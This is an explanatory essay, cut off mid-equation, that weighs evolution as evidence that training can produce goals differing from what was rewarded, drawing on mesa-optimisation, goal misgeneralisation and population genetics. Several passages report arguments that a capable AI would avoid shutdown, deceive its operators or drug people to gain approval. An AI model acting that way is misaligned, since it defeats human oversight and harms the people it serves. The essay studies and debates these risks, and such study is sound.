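# Human desires as evidence that selection can produce goals that depart from what was selected for

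## The argument from human desires, and the terms it needs

The argument from human desires is used in AI safety to explain where a trained system's goals come from. Natural selection favoured the genes that left the most copies of themselves, yet the people it produced mostly do not care how many copies of their genes they leave. They care about things such as food, sex, status and love. Many writers on AI conclude that training a neural network could likewise produce a system that pursues something other than what its developers rewarded.

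Some couples enjoy sex and use contraception. Their enjoyment evolved because ancestors who found sex pleasant had more of it and left more children, which spread the genes behind the pleasure. For nearly all of that history, sex led to children often enough that enjoying it helped people reproduce. Contraception now lets couples keep the pleasure and prevent the pregnancy, and these couples feel no conflict about it because they never aimed to copy their genes.

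The argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection favoured reproductive fitness.
2. It did so by installing desires that tracked fitness in the environments where our ancestors lived, and not by installing a desire for fitness itself.
3. In new environments those desires lead people away from fitness.
4. Other processes of the same general kind, the training of neural networks among them, may do the same to what they produce.

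Evidence from biology and psychology can directly support or undermine the argument's claims about humans. Extending the argument to neural networks means inferring from one case to another, which requires an account of what natural selection and neural network training have in common.

### Hill-climbing, criteria and goals

They share a method called hill-climbing, which makes small changes and keeps the ones that score better on some criterion. It is like walking uphill in thick fog, guided only by the slope underfoot.

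In evolution, the changes are mutations and the score is reproduction. In his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, describes how the human sweet tooth evolved. An ancestor who liked sugar ate an apple and reproduced. Others did the same, and after many generations the whole population carried the gene variant for liking sugar, though nothing had planned for that result.

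A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, and the network has to turn that list into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. A cost function measures how wrong the answers are over a set of labelled pictures, and training adjusts the parameters to make the cost smaller. The basic method, gradient descent, repeats a single step:

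θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇C(θ(old))

Here θ stands for the parameters, C for the cost, ∇C for the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and η for the step size. The method lowers the cost, which is equivalent to raising the score.

The selection criterion is whatever the search rewards. In machine training, developers write it down as a number to reduce (a "loss") or increase (a "reward"). Evolution has no written criterion, but the usual candidate is inclusive fitness, an individual's genetic contribution to later generations through its own offspring and its effect on relatives' offspring. A woman who helps to raise her sister's children can add to her inclusive fitness without having children of her own. Biologists also speak of relative fitness, which is how fast a gene variant spreads compared with its rivals, whether the population grows or shrinks. Researchers disagree about whether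 selection optimises any single quantity.

An internal goal, by contrast, is what the organism or system pursues when it chooses among actions. Internal goals are often proxies, things that correlated with the criterion during selection, as sweetness did with nutrition. In animals, the proxies come largely from the reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for a learner (roughly, what feels good and what feels bad). Yudkowsky's essay uses the example of the taste bud, a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry. It helps the animal get food only indirectly, by making it want more foods like the one it has just eaten.

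A proxy can diverge from the criterion after a distribution shift, a change between the situations in which a system was selected or trained and those in which it later acts. Biologists call one result evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that served fitness in past environments no longer does so in a new one. For the couple, cheap and reliable contraception is the distribution shift. Whether their desire for sex has become a mismatch depends on how many children they end up with.

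### A search that produces another searcher

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied most of the vocabulary that AI researchers now use for this argument, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system is good for from what it aims at. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a tool that would, but the cap itself runs no search and has no aim. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. This definition depends on a system's inner workings, so behaviour alone does not show whether the system is an optimiser. Gradient descent is an optimiser. A neural network may or may not be one, and an ordinary image classifier is not.

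The search may sometimes find a network that itself searches. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" for below, as the opposite of "meta") and the process that found it the base optimiser. The base objective is the selection criterion, and the mesa-objective is the internal goal of a system that plans. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training; nobody programs it. If it differs from the base objective, the system has an inner misalignment. If the base objective was a poor statement of what the developers wanted, there is an outer alignment problem, which would remain even if the two objectives matched perfectly.

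Their toy example shows how the gap opens. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The criterion is

O(base) = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise.

But in these mazes another objective is equivalent to it:

O(alt) = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get the same score on every training run, so the score cannot favour one over the other. Their behaviour may differ in a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors. Hubinger and colleagues call the agent robustly aligned if it goes to a blue door, and say it was only pseudo-aligned all along if it goes to the red objects. The red-seeker still navigates competently, but to the wrong thing, and later researchers named this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation.

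The couple using contraceptives parallels the maze example: children correspond to doors, and sexual pleasure to redness. Hubinger and colleagues draw the parallel themselves. Most organisms, such as plants, follow rules of thumb that evolution selected, without trying to achieve anything. Human brains also search for ways to reach goals, which lets people do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers or deciding to have no children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. An existence proof shows that hill-climbing can produce a planner with goals of its own, but not how likely that is.

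### From Dawkins to the present

The comparison is much older than the worry about AI, and the writers who began it sided with humans over their genes. Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) described genes as replicators, things that pass on their structure by being copied, and bodies as the vehicles that carry them. A replicator's success meant only a larger share among its rivals. Dawkins added that only humans could rebel against their replicators, and he counted contraception as a small example.

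In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett turned the picture into an engineering problem. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and so hibernates until 2401. A fixed shelter could not move if someone decided to build a road through it, so the sleeper has a giant robot built to carry the capsule. Because the sleeper cannot steer, the robot must form its own plans, find its own energy and deal with other robots built for the same purpose. It will also derive secondary goals from its main one, and some of these may take it far afield for a century at a time. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission. On Dennett's view, people correspond to the robot and their genes to the sleeper.

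Dennett was arguing that human thoughts have their meaning in the same derivative way as the robot's would, and he was not discussing machine safety. Still, the story already contains a designer who cannot supervise and a machine that has to improvise. Dennett noted the obvious disanalogy that the sleeper plans ahead and natural selection does not. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled his surprise at philosophers who dismissed the idea as too radical, when the underlying biology was not controversial.

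The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made the point most concisely in "The Psychological Foundations of Culture" (1992). Yudkowsky's essay credits that work with the idea that organisms are adaptation-executers and not fitness-maximisers, meaning that an organism acts on dispositions that past selection built, without working out what would serve its genes today.

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich developed Dawkins's remark into a programme. The title refers to changes in thinking that might let people get beyond the interests of the replicators and set their own goals. *What drives the human*, a review of the book in Prospect, illustrates the idea with contraception. People who use it pursue the vehicle's goal, pleasure, and frustrate the goal that the genes "meant" the pleasure to serve. Stanovich sees this gap between people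 and their genes as an opportunity. Writers on AI use the same idea with different roles, putting humans in the place of the genes and a machine in the place of the humans who rebel.

Yudkowsky's essay of 2007 does not yet make that move, but it sharpens the mechanism. A Phillips screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, whatever its designer had in mind, because the designer's purpose is not a part of the screwdriver. The taste bud is in the same position. Its cause lies in a long run of ancestors who ate and reproduced; its consequence today, on Yudkowsky's telling, runs from chocolate to weight gain to fewer dates and fewer children. Only its physical structure is there in the tongue. (He offers that last chain as an illustration, without figures, and it is less secure than the rest.)

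Hubinger and colleagues then restated the idea in machine learning terms. They wanted to replace an older name for the inner searcher, "optimization daemon", partly because of its human connotations. That name had come out of discussions of humans and evolution.

Two essays from 2022 made the argument more consequential. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky argued that even hard training on an exact loss function does not give a system that function as an internal goal it will keep pursuing in new environments, and he used humans and inclusive fitness as his example. He also stressed that technology, including contraception, arrived in one burst, too fast for natural selection to respond. Byrnes's later review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, treats the other 2022 essay as an elaboration of a point in *AGI Ruin*.

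That other essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, is by Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute. In his account, apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of fitness, since they could not reason about fitness. Their human descendants can, but they did not switch to pursuing fitness, and they invented condoms.

Soares concludes from this that capabilities generalise further than alignment does. Humans reached the moon without generations of selection among rocket engineers, because people learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from very different tasks and can apply them almost anywhere. But accurate thinking can serve any goal, and nothing comparably strong pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. Soares therefore expects that at some point an AI will become competent far outside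 its training while its good behaviour does not carry over. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* takes its title from his name for this scenario. He grants that human developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the difficulty and adjust their training, but he does not find the current proposals promising.

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general audience in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the problem is that training shapes a system's motives only indirectly. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food did better, but selection gave them an enjoyment of the taste of sugar. Once their descendants had enough control over the world, they made sucralose, which has the taste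 but none of the energy. Developers likewise cannot insert a wish to be helpful. They can only reward an outward sign of it, such as people's approval, and a system with more power than it had in training might find that it gets the most approval by drugging people. Or it might develop an odd preference that is best satisfied by something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will almost certainly fail to produce drives that stay aligned with human well-being outside training.

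The book's other evolutionary example, the peacock's tail, supports the claim that the results of hill-climbing are hard to foresee, but not the claim that they depart from the selection criterion. The summary counts the tail among traits that seem to run counter to survival, and it does make the bird easier for predators to see and slower to escape. On the standard account, however, the tail also attracts mates, so the bird has more offspring despite the added danger, and that is what selection favors. The claim that results depart from the criterion therefore depends on the sucralose example.

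### A weak version and a strong one

The argument from human desires can be used to support a weak conclusion or a much stronger one. The weak conclusion is that a trained system may end up with goals that differ from its criterion by some unknown amount, and that developers should plan for this. The strong conclusion is that the human record shows a catastrophic difference to be the default outcome. The "existence proof" of Hubinger and colleagues requires only the weak conclusion, while the "almost certainly" of the 2025 book requires something close to the strong one, though the book also argues for that claim on grounds other than evolution.

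People who accept the weak version and balk at the strong one usually begin by pointing out how little human desires have changed. Modern people want roughly what their ancestors wanted. They can follow the motives in *Gilgamesh* or Homer without much help, most of them still want children, and low birth rates are recent enough that nobody knows whether they will last. What has changed is the consequences of the desires. There is a further objection about machines. Early humans were unable to represent fitness at all, so selection had to work through hunger and lust, whereas developers could train a capable system on one explicit goal from the start. Its alignment might then be better than ours. (Yudkowsky's claim about exact loss functions is a direct denial of this.)

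The reply on behalf of the strong version is that behaviour can change even when desires stay constant. Desires differ in how specific they are. Blinking hardly has a goal apart from the act. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death specify almost no particular action, so people have to work out what to do. For most of history, people could do little about smallpox. Then, within an instant on the evolutionary timescale, they built laboratories and international bodies and eradicated it, without acquiring any new desire. A system with similarly abstract goals could change its behaviour just as abruptly once it understood more or could do more. Some who argue this way see no need for a separate strong version, because abstract drives and a change in circumstances are enough.

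The sceptics answer that ancient people would have welcomed the end of smallpox. If an AI's drives carried over into new situations that way, people would generally like the result.

This last answer assumes a lot. The resemblance between modern and ancient desires shows that the proxies have stayed the same, but the problem the argument describes arises when the proxy stays the same and the world changes. An AI that wanted approval in training and still wants it afterwards may drug people to get it. The smallpox case reassures only people who already share the drive behind it. On the other side, the examples in the strong version show that behaviour can change suddenly, but they give very little evidence of how much of the criterion is lost when it does. Arguing from a sudden change to a catastrophe requires some measure of that loss.

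### Three tests of departure

"Departing from fitness" can mean at least three things, and the literature moves between them rather freely.

An organism passes the representation test if its mind has fitness as a goal. Soares applies this test when he denies that humans "optimize mentally" for inclusive fitness, as do Hubinger and colleagues when they observe that people place no explicit value on the frequency of their gene variants. Humans depart from fitness on this test, but critics of Soares note that noble families schemed for their bloodlines over many centuries, and a wish for heirs is closer to fitness than a wish for sugar is. The test is also very easy to fail, even for organisms that reproduce successfully. An oak fails it because it has no goals, and a couple who have never heard of genes may fail it while raising nine children.

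The attainment test is whether people's behaviour yields less fitness than they could have attained. Applying it requires estimating what else they could have done with the means they had, and how many descendants they would have had as a result. Yudkowsky writes that nobody with the deliberate aim of maximising inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. Even if that is right, one cookie is a very small shortfall. Contraception seems to be a much larger one, but its use alone doesn't establish a shortfall, because parents who put off a child until they can support it may have as many surviving grandchildren as parents who did not wait. Premise 3 can therefore be settled only with figures on descendants.

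The lineage test is whether the lineage actually declines. So far humans do very well on it. They vastly outnumber every other ape, and some critics think this makes them about the worst example of failure anyone could have chosen. A decline would also need careful interpretation. A meteorite can shrink a population even if nothing is wrong with its members' goals. And while a population shrinks, some gene variants still become more common relative to others, which is all that relative fitness requires.

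The tests can give different results. Suppose every couple could raise six children but raises three. Fitness is not their goal and they fall well short of what they could attain, yet their numbers grow. The condom example in Soares's essay, taken by itself, establishes a departure on the representation test and makes one on the attainment test plausible. The strong version of the argument, which involves catastrophe, needs a departure on the scale of a decline in numbers. For developers, that would mean a system under which the thing they trained for largely disappears.

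How far a goal departs from the criterion is also separate from whether it is opposed to the criterion. A goal is opposed if it aims at less of the criterion, and indifferent if the amount doesn't affect whether the goal is satisfied. A taste for sweetness is indifferent to fitness. The couple's use of contraception is mostly indifferent too, despite Dawkins's and Stanovich's talk of rebellion. They want the pleasure and do not want a baby this year, and the loss of gene copies is a side effect they don't think about. Someone who stayed childless in order to leave fewer copies of their genes would have an opposed goal, but there cannot be many such people.

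Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that AI would be indifferent to humans. In AI Frontiers' summary, they compare this to how people treat orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still clear their forests because they want the land. Soares adds that a capable system would have reason to avoid shutdown, and to deceive its operators when that helped, whatever its goal. The human case has no counterpart to these incentives, because natural selection cannot detect that a couple is using condoms and intervene to correct them, so the couple has no reason to hide it.

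## What natural selection favours

The argument's first premise is that natural selection favoured reproductive fitness. Nobody in the debate denies that gene variants spread when their carriers leave more offspring. But population genetics gives much less support to the premise when people take it to mean that selection was aiming at fitness or that selection makes populations fitter.

Take two variants of a gene, A and B, in an organism that reproduces by copying itself. Each carrier of A leaves three surviving offspring and then dies, and each carrier of B leaves four. With ten of each at the start, seven generations produce 21,870 carriers of A and 163,840 of B. B's share has gone from 50% to about 88%. Over one generation, B's share p changes by

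Δp = p(1 − p)(w(B) − w(A)) / w̄

where w(A) and w(B) are the two fitnesses and w̄ is the average fitness of the population. In the first generation that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 / 3.5, or about 7 percentage points.

B's share of the population depends only on the ratio of the two fitnesses. If a run of terrible winters cut both to a tenth of their values, to 0.3 and 0.4, B's share would be the same in each generation as before and still reach 88%, while the population would fall to less than a thousandth of its original size.

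### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The Price equation, named after George Price, extends this bookkeeping from gene variants to any quantity z that organisms can have more or less of, such as height:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The left side is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is the effect of selection. If taller individuals leave more offspring, height and fitness have a positive covariance, and average height rises. The second term is the effect of transmission, where Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring. Mutation, for example, might make offspring a little shorter than their parents.

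Now let z be fitness itself. If offspring are exact copies of their parents and each type's fitness stays constant, the second term is zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is just its variance, so

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

In the example, the variance is 0.25 and average fitness rises from 3.5 to about 3.57. Variance is never negative, so under these conditions average fitness cannot fall. This is a simple form of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives it this way and shows that the guarantee holds only if mutation is very rare. Without any mutation, average fitness stops rising at the highest fitness already present in the original population, which is 4 in the example.

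Sexual reproduction makes the conditions stricter, because each child receives a new combination of genes. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes the classic case in which average fitness reliably rises. In this case, selection acts on a single gene, mating is random, fitness does not depend on how common each variant is, and types differ only in survival. If any of these conditions fails, average fitness is no longer guaranteed to rise. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a model with two genes in which selection lowers average fitness. This can happen because a gene that helps a parent may do harm in combination with the child's other genes, and selection acts only on how well the gene's current carriers do.

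Fisher nevertheless insisted that his theorem was exact. According to Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, essentially everyone had taken it for a claim about the long-run path of a population. Price in 1972, and Warren Ewens more fully in 1989, showed that Fisher had meant something else. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* sets out the point for a simple genetic model by splitting the total change in average fitness into two parts:

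Δw̄ = b·Δp + p′·Δb

Here p stands for the frequencies of the gene variants, p′ for their frequencies one generation later, and b for each variant's average effect on fitness. (A constant baseline counts as one of the effects.) The first part is how much average fitness would have changed if the effects had stayed the same. Fisher's theorem covers only this part, which cannot be negative. The second part comes from changes in the effects, and it can be large and negative.

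Average relative fitness is 1 by definition in every generation, so an equal and opposite "environmental change" always cancels any increase from selection, as *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) shows. With absolute fitness, the two changes need not cancel exactly, but *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* says that a species' net improvement should be about zero on average, and notes that Fisher already understood this.

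### Selection that shrinks a population

Selection can make a growing population shrink, even without bad weather or mutation. This happens most easily under frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's fitness depends on how common it or its rivals are. A textbook example begins with bushes that bear a lot of fruit. Some evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die, so the trees spread. But growing a trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit. Once every plant is a tree, they all put energy into trunks and shade one another, and each leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did.

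Some invented numbers show how far this can go. Let carriers of a variant always leave 1.1 times as many offspring as non-carriers, and let each non-carrier leave 1.05 − 0.2p, where p is the carriers' share. Every additional carrier makes life slightly worse for everybody. The average number of offspring is then

w̄ = (1.05 − 0.2p)(1 + 0.1p)

| Generation | Carriers' share | Offspring per non-carrier | Offspring per carrier | Population change per generation |
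|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.048 | 1.153 | +4.9% |
| about 48 | 50% | 0.950 | 1.045 | −0.2% |
| about 96 | 99% | 0.852 | 0.937 | −6.4% |

The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a tenth each generation, which takes the carriers from 1% to 99% in about 96 generations. The population peaks at more than five times its original size around generation 47, then falls to about 60% of its original size by generation 96. As the last non-carriers disappear, the decline settles at 6.5% a generation, which halves the population roughly every ten generations.

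This is consistent with Fisher's theorem. When carriers make up half the population, the spread of the variant by itself would raise average fitness by 0.0023 in the next generation. But the additional carriers also lower everyone's fitness, which reduces the average by 0.0050, for a net fall of 0.0027. The variant still gains on its rival in every generation as average fitness falls.

### Whether selection maximises anything

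Evolutionary ecologists routinely assume that selection maximises fitness, but most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify the assumption. Birch begins by distinguishing four meanings of the claim. It could mean that selection maximises a population's average fitness or that each individual does the best thing available to it, and either version could describe the equilibrium that evolution reaches or the direction in which it moves.

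Average fitness does badly on both counts. It falls in the tree example, and Birch cites models in which a population settles at a stable point where average fitness is at a minimum. He rejects the defence that Fisher's term isolates the effect of selection, so that any losses must have another cause, because selection changes gene frequencies and those frequencies often determine a gene's effects. In the tree example, selection made the carriers common, which lowered everyone's fitness.

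Part of this disagreement is about definitions. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* treats the theorem as essentially a proposal for how to define fitness and what counts as "due to natural selection", which gives a powerful result for anyone who accepts both definitions. *The purpose of adaptation* goes further, treating the theorem as a formal foundation for the view that organisms look as if their purpose were to maximise fitness, though they may not fully succeed.

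The claim about individuals is more promising. A plant that could choose would always grow a trunk, because plants with trunks leave more offspring than plants without them, however many of each there are. When every plant has a trunk, each is doing the best it can given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. They would all leave more offspring if none had trunks, but a single plant cannot bring that about by giving up its own.

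The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give the idea of organisms as maximisers a general mathematical basis. His "Formal Darwinism" project connects the Price equation to economists' models of choice, in which an agent picks the option that maximises some quantity. In Grafen's work, that quantity is expected relative fitness for organisms that do not affect one another, and inclusive fitness for social organisms. He proves that if individuals don't differ in fitness, and no available alternative would spread if it appeared, then every individual is doing as well as it can.

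Birch accepts Grafen's proofs but doubts that they describe the states in which evolving populations settle. His main examples resemble sickle-cell anaemia, in which one copy of a variant protects against malaria and two copies cause disease. Suppose the best combination is one copy of each of two variants, and everyone in a population has it. Grafen's conditions hold, but after one round of random mating only half the offspring have that combination. The population then settles into a stable mixture that still includes many individuals with a worse one. Grafen has drawn attention to such cases himself, and he still expects something close to maximisation outside particular kinds of circumstances. His proofs also assume no mutation and, for the most part, that fitness does not depend on frequency.

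In Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory", which Birch also discusses, a population stops temporarily where its genetics hold it up, until new mutations get it moving again. It reaches a final stop, where individuals are making their best responses, only if the environment stays the same for long enough. Whether it did is a historical question that we can't settle by theory.

The philosopher Samir Okasha comes to a similar conclusion in his 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. A biologist who treats an organism as an agent may describe a cactus as if it wanted to survive and had adopted spines as a strategy. According to Wilson's review, Okasha thinks this is legitimate so long as the organism's traits evolved to serve the single end of its fitness, but that treating selection itself as an agent often leads to confusion. He finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that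 selection maximises fitness. A claim that a particular trait is well adapted needs evidence about that trait.

This damages the argument from human desires less than one might expect. Its first premise needs only the claim that selection favoured certain desires at each step, as when ancestors with a taste for sugar left more descendants than their rivals did. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, whom Birch quotes, thinks hill-climbing metaphors "too crude" for real inheritance. His objection weakens the claim that a population rises steadily to a peak of fitness, but it does much less to weaken the claim that selection is a search that keeps whatever scores better, even if overall fitness falls in the meantime. The argument can no longer assume that our ancestors stood at a peak of fitness from which modern people have fallen. They too may have been well short of any maximum, so new environments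 may not explain all of today's shortfall.

### A target that keeps moving

Some critics accept this arithmetic but deny that fitness is what is selected for. They hold that traits are selected for, and that fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait.

In their example, a breeder who likes pale moths has a hundred of them. Of these, 36 carry two copies of a "light" variant, 48 carry one and 16 carry none. She breeds from all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, because those are the moths that look pale to her. The light variant's frequency rises from 60% to 67.5% in one generation. Its fitness is now higher than its rival's, but the same would be true of any other variant she had chosen to breed for. It would be strange to say that she was breeding for fitness, when she wanted pale moths. The equations stay the same if she is replaced by birds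 that eat the moths they can spot.

Selection can also reverse direction. Pale peppered moths were the norm in England until soot darkened the cities. Birds there then spared more of the dark moths, which became common until the air was cleaner. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, which helps them while their neighbours are vulnerable. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it and then the antidote, after which the toxin is useful again. The critics conclude that selection never optimised humans for one thing called fitness, but favoured many particular traits at different times, including caring for one's children, and that people largely still have these traits.

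The comparison between the breeder and the birds leaves out the order of causes. The breeder could have chosen "pale" or "dark" at random, and her choice would have determined which moths were fitter. With the birds, the state of the tree trunks came first, and each colour spread when moths of that colour were more likely to survive and breed. Survival and reproduction explain why pale moths were common, then rare in the cities, then common again, which a list of the favoured colours at each date would not. So if anything deserves to be called the criterion, it is reproduction.

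The argument does not need a fixed target anyway. The Go-playing program AlphaGo improved by playing against versions of itself, and in training of that kind a trick that beats early opponents stops earning reward once later ones learn to answer it. Making the toxin corresponds to such a trick. For the bacteria, winning meant leaving more descendants than their rivals, and that did not change. This answers the critics' objection that AlphaGo was rewarded for winning throughout, whereas selection favoured making the toxin and then favoured not making it.

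A taste for sugar can have diverged from fitness even if selection was favouring many other traits in the same period and later stopped favouring some of them. Some critics accept the weak version of the argument, that selection can produce goals that depart from what was selected for. Their objection has more force against the strong version, which uses human motives to predict the results of training. If a long series of changing pressures shaped humans, their mixed motives are poor evidence of what training on one steady criterion would produce.

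### Human numbers as a measure of success

Jacob Cannell sees humans as evidence for the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He accuses Soares of criticising one detail of the design, its lack of an explicit desire for fitness, while ignoring how well the design has done. He doesn't count individuals' failure to reproduce against his view either, because in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals ever reproduce, and selection depends on some of them failing.

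Cannell thinks a failure of alignment would look like extinction. If intelligence tended to turn a species away from reproducing, he argues, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier civilisations, built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that lost interest in having young. He admits that nobody would be here to ask if our own ancestors had lost interest too. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence about whether intelligent species tend to fail in this way, because we would also expect it if human-like intelligence is very rare.

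The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre replied that Cannell had used the wrong measure of success, because selection promotes variants that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever the total number of copies. TekhneMakre imagined a gene A that helps its carriers a little and harms the whole species a little with every copy, and a gene B that does the reverse. A takes over even if the species dies out as a result, and B disappears. The tree example is a numerical case of gene A. Its carriers win without any limit on the species' room to grow, at least in a single well-mixed population, although TekhneMakre thought the result depended on such a limit.

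A measure of what selection favours has to allow for results that are bad, even very bad, for the species. Cannell thought the relative measure should be rejected because it would give a perfect score to a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten but ended up in all ten. Most people would call that result a failure, but selection can produce it.

His better reply was that a species is made up of many partly separate populations, and those that a harmful gene ruins will lose ground to others, so selection between populations works against such genes. TekhneMakre agreed that this happens but argued that the vast majority of the selection that shaped humans was between variants within the lineage. They disagreed about how much selection occurred at each level, and neither gave figures.

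TekhneMakre also objected to choosing the target after seeing the result. Anyone who runs a large search and then declares its most extreme outcome to have been the goal will never find a misalignment. The size of the human population is an extreme outcome, but it is only one possible measure. Another participant proposed total body mass, by which cattle exceed humans because we breed them for food. A further commenter pointed out that the record so far fits endlessly many criteria equally well, so it can't settle which was the real one. Two such criteria are copies of genes in DNA and copies in any medium that does the same job. If people one day moved their minds into computers, they would score zero on the first and perhaps very high on the second.

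The broadest proposed criterion is existence itself. On this view, selection favours whatever comes into being and lasts, including genes, memorable ideas and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Humans then look surprisingly well aligned with selection, because they may spread to other galaxies, which very few things could do. But the Price equation doesn't imply that selection favours existence itself, and selection will favour individuals that are driving their own group to extinction. Survival and expansion are also useful for almost any goal, so a species can be good at them without having inherited them as goals. A further objection is that a dead universe at a uniform temperature would meet the criterion extremely well, because it would last.

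Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the dispute in a published dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. TekhneMakre argued that the large human population is a by-product of power, since people develop technology for their own reasons and, for the time being, it also multiplies their DNA. Cannell answered that "for the time being" assumes the disaster the argument is supposed to prove. TekhneMakre did give up the idea that evolution has a utility function, a ranking of long-run futures like a planner's, and so replaced "misaligned with evolution" with "selection-misaligned", which describes a planner that came out of strong selection for one thing and pursues another. This change is close to what Okasha recommends, and it does not weaken the argument.

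*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post from January 2026, argues that selection spreads heritable traits, and that the DNA molecules encoding them matter only as a means. If selection favoured copies of the molecule itself, organisms could easily make more by packing several additional genomes into each cell. They generally don't, and human red blood cells even discard theirs. The post concludes that people who want to pass on some of their traits already want what selection favours, and says that most people do want a future full of others like themselves. It adds that a stronger drive to reproduce might have produced fewer people in the end, since our other drives led to industry, which led to the population explosion.

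The point about molecules is right, but it does not support the conclusion. Other people's children can satisfy a wish for a future full of people broadly like oneself, because nearly all humans are broadly alike. Selection works on the differences between variants, and such a wish does not help one's own variants spread relative to anyone else's. One commenter asked how anybody could measure whether industry depended on a moderate interest in babies. The post accepts the weak version of the argument.

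Most people in this dispute apply different tests. Cannell uses the lineage test, and the claim about existence extends that test to anything that lasts. TekhneMakre, like Soares, uses the representation test in observing that few people try to spread their genes. The critics who cite the moths use it too, but they look in the mind for the particular desires that selection favoured rather than for fitness. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* applies the representation test to the wish to pass on traits and the lineage test to the population explosion. TekhneMakre also uses the attainment test in saying that people reproduce far less than they could. So does the commenter on the January post who judged that humans produce babies at a rate far better than chance but far below their maximum.

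## Why selection installs desires for food and sex, not only for descendants

The argument's second premise is that selection gave people an enjoyment of sugar and sex for their own sake, even though it favours whatever leaves more descendants. A creature that wanted nothing but descendants would eat and mate only in order to have young. People are not like this largely because a single life contains very little information about what leads to descendants.

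### What one life can teach

Suppose that the people in some population have two surviving children each on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and that eating a certain berry raises the average by 0.02. Someone who wanted only descendants would like to know about this berry. To find out, they could compare people who eat it with people who don't, and the number of lives they would need in each group is

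n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation and d is the difference the berry makes. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With σ = 2 and d = 0.02, each group needs about 157,000 lives. A person has only one life, and can't count their children until most of it is over. Even a berry that added half a child would require about 250 lives in each group.

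Selection over many generations amounts to the same comparison. Imagine a population of 10,000 adults, half of whom carry a gene variant that makes them like the berry. Each generation adds 5,000 lives to each group, so each group reaches 157,000 in about 31 generations, or roughly 800 years. Under the simple inheritance of the earlier examples, the carriers' 1% advantage takes a variant from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations. Most new variants with so small an advantage die out by chance while they are still rare, so many useful tastes never spread. But anyone who inherits a taste for the berry benefits from all those ancestral lives without having to learn anything about children.

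Sweetness follows a bite within seconds, many times a day. A child who desires it can therefore learn from experience in a week which bushes have the sweet berries.

The economists Robson and Robalino (2025) give a smaller example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A yields one child with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. Someone who knows neither option tries each once, then commits to whichever gave more children, or tosses a coin after a tie. They end up with B, the worse option, one time in three. People with an inborn preference for A average 5/3 children from the option they commit to, while those who try both average 14/9. This 7% advantage doubles the number of people with the inborn preference relative to those who try both about every ten generations.

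### Models that treat evolution as a designer

Economists explain why selection left people some choice, instead of fixing their behaviour completely, by comparing evolution to a firm's owner and the individual to its manager. The owner wants profit but cannot see what happens each day, so she writes a contract that makes the manager want roughly the right things and leaves the details to him. The counterpart of the contract is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the individual wants it. Treating evolution as a designer is a metaphor for competition among individuals with different utility functions. Most of these models derive the winning function without modelling the competition itself.

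Robson and Robalino illustrate this with foraging. An individual divides their time among several foods and chooses a place to look for each one. Offspring arrive at a rate

λ(π₁p₁, π₂p₂, ...)

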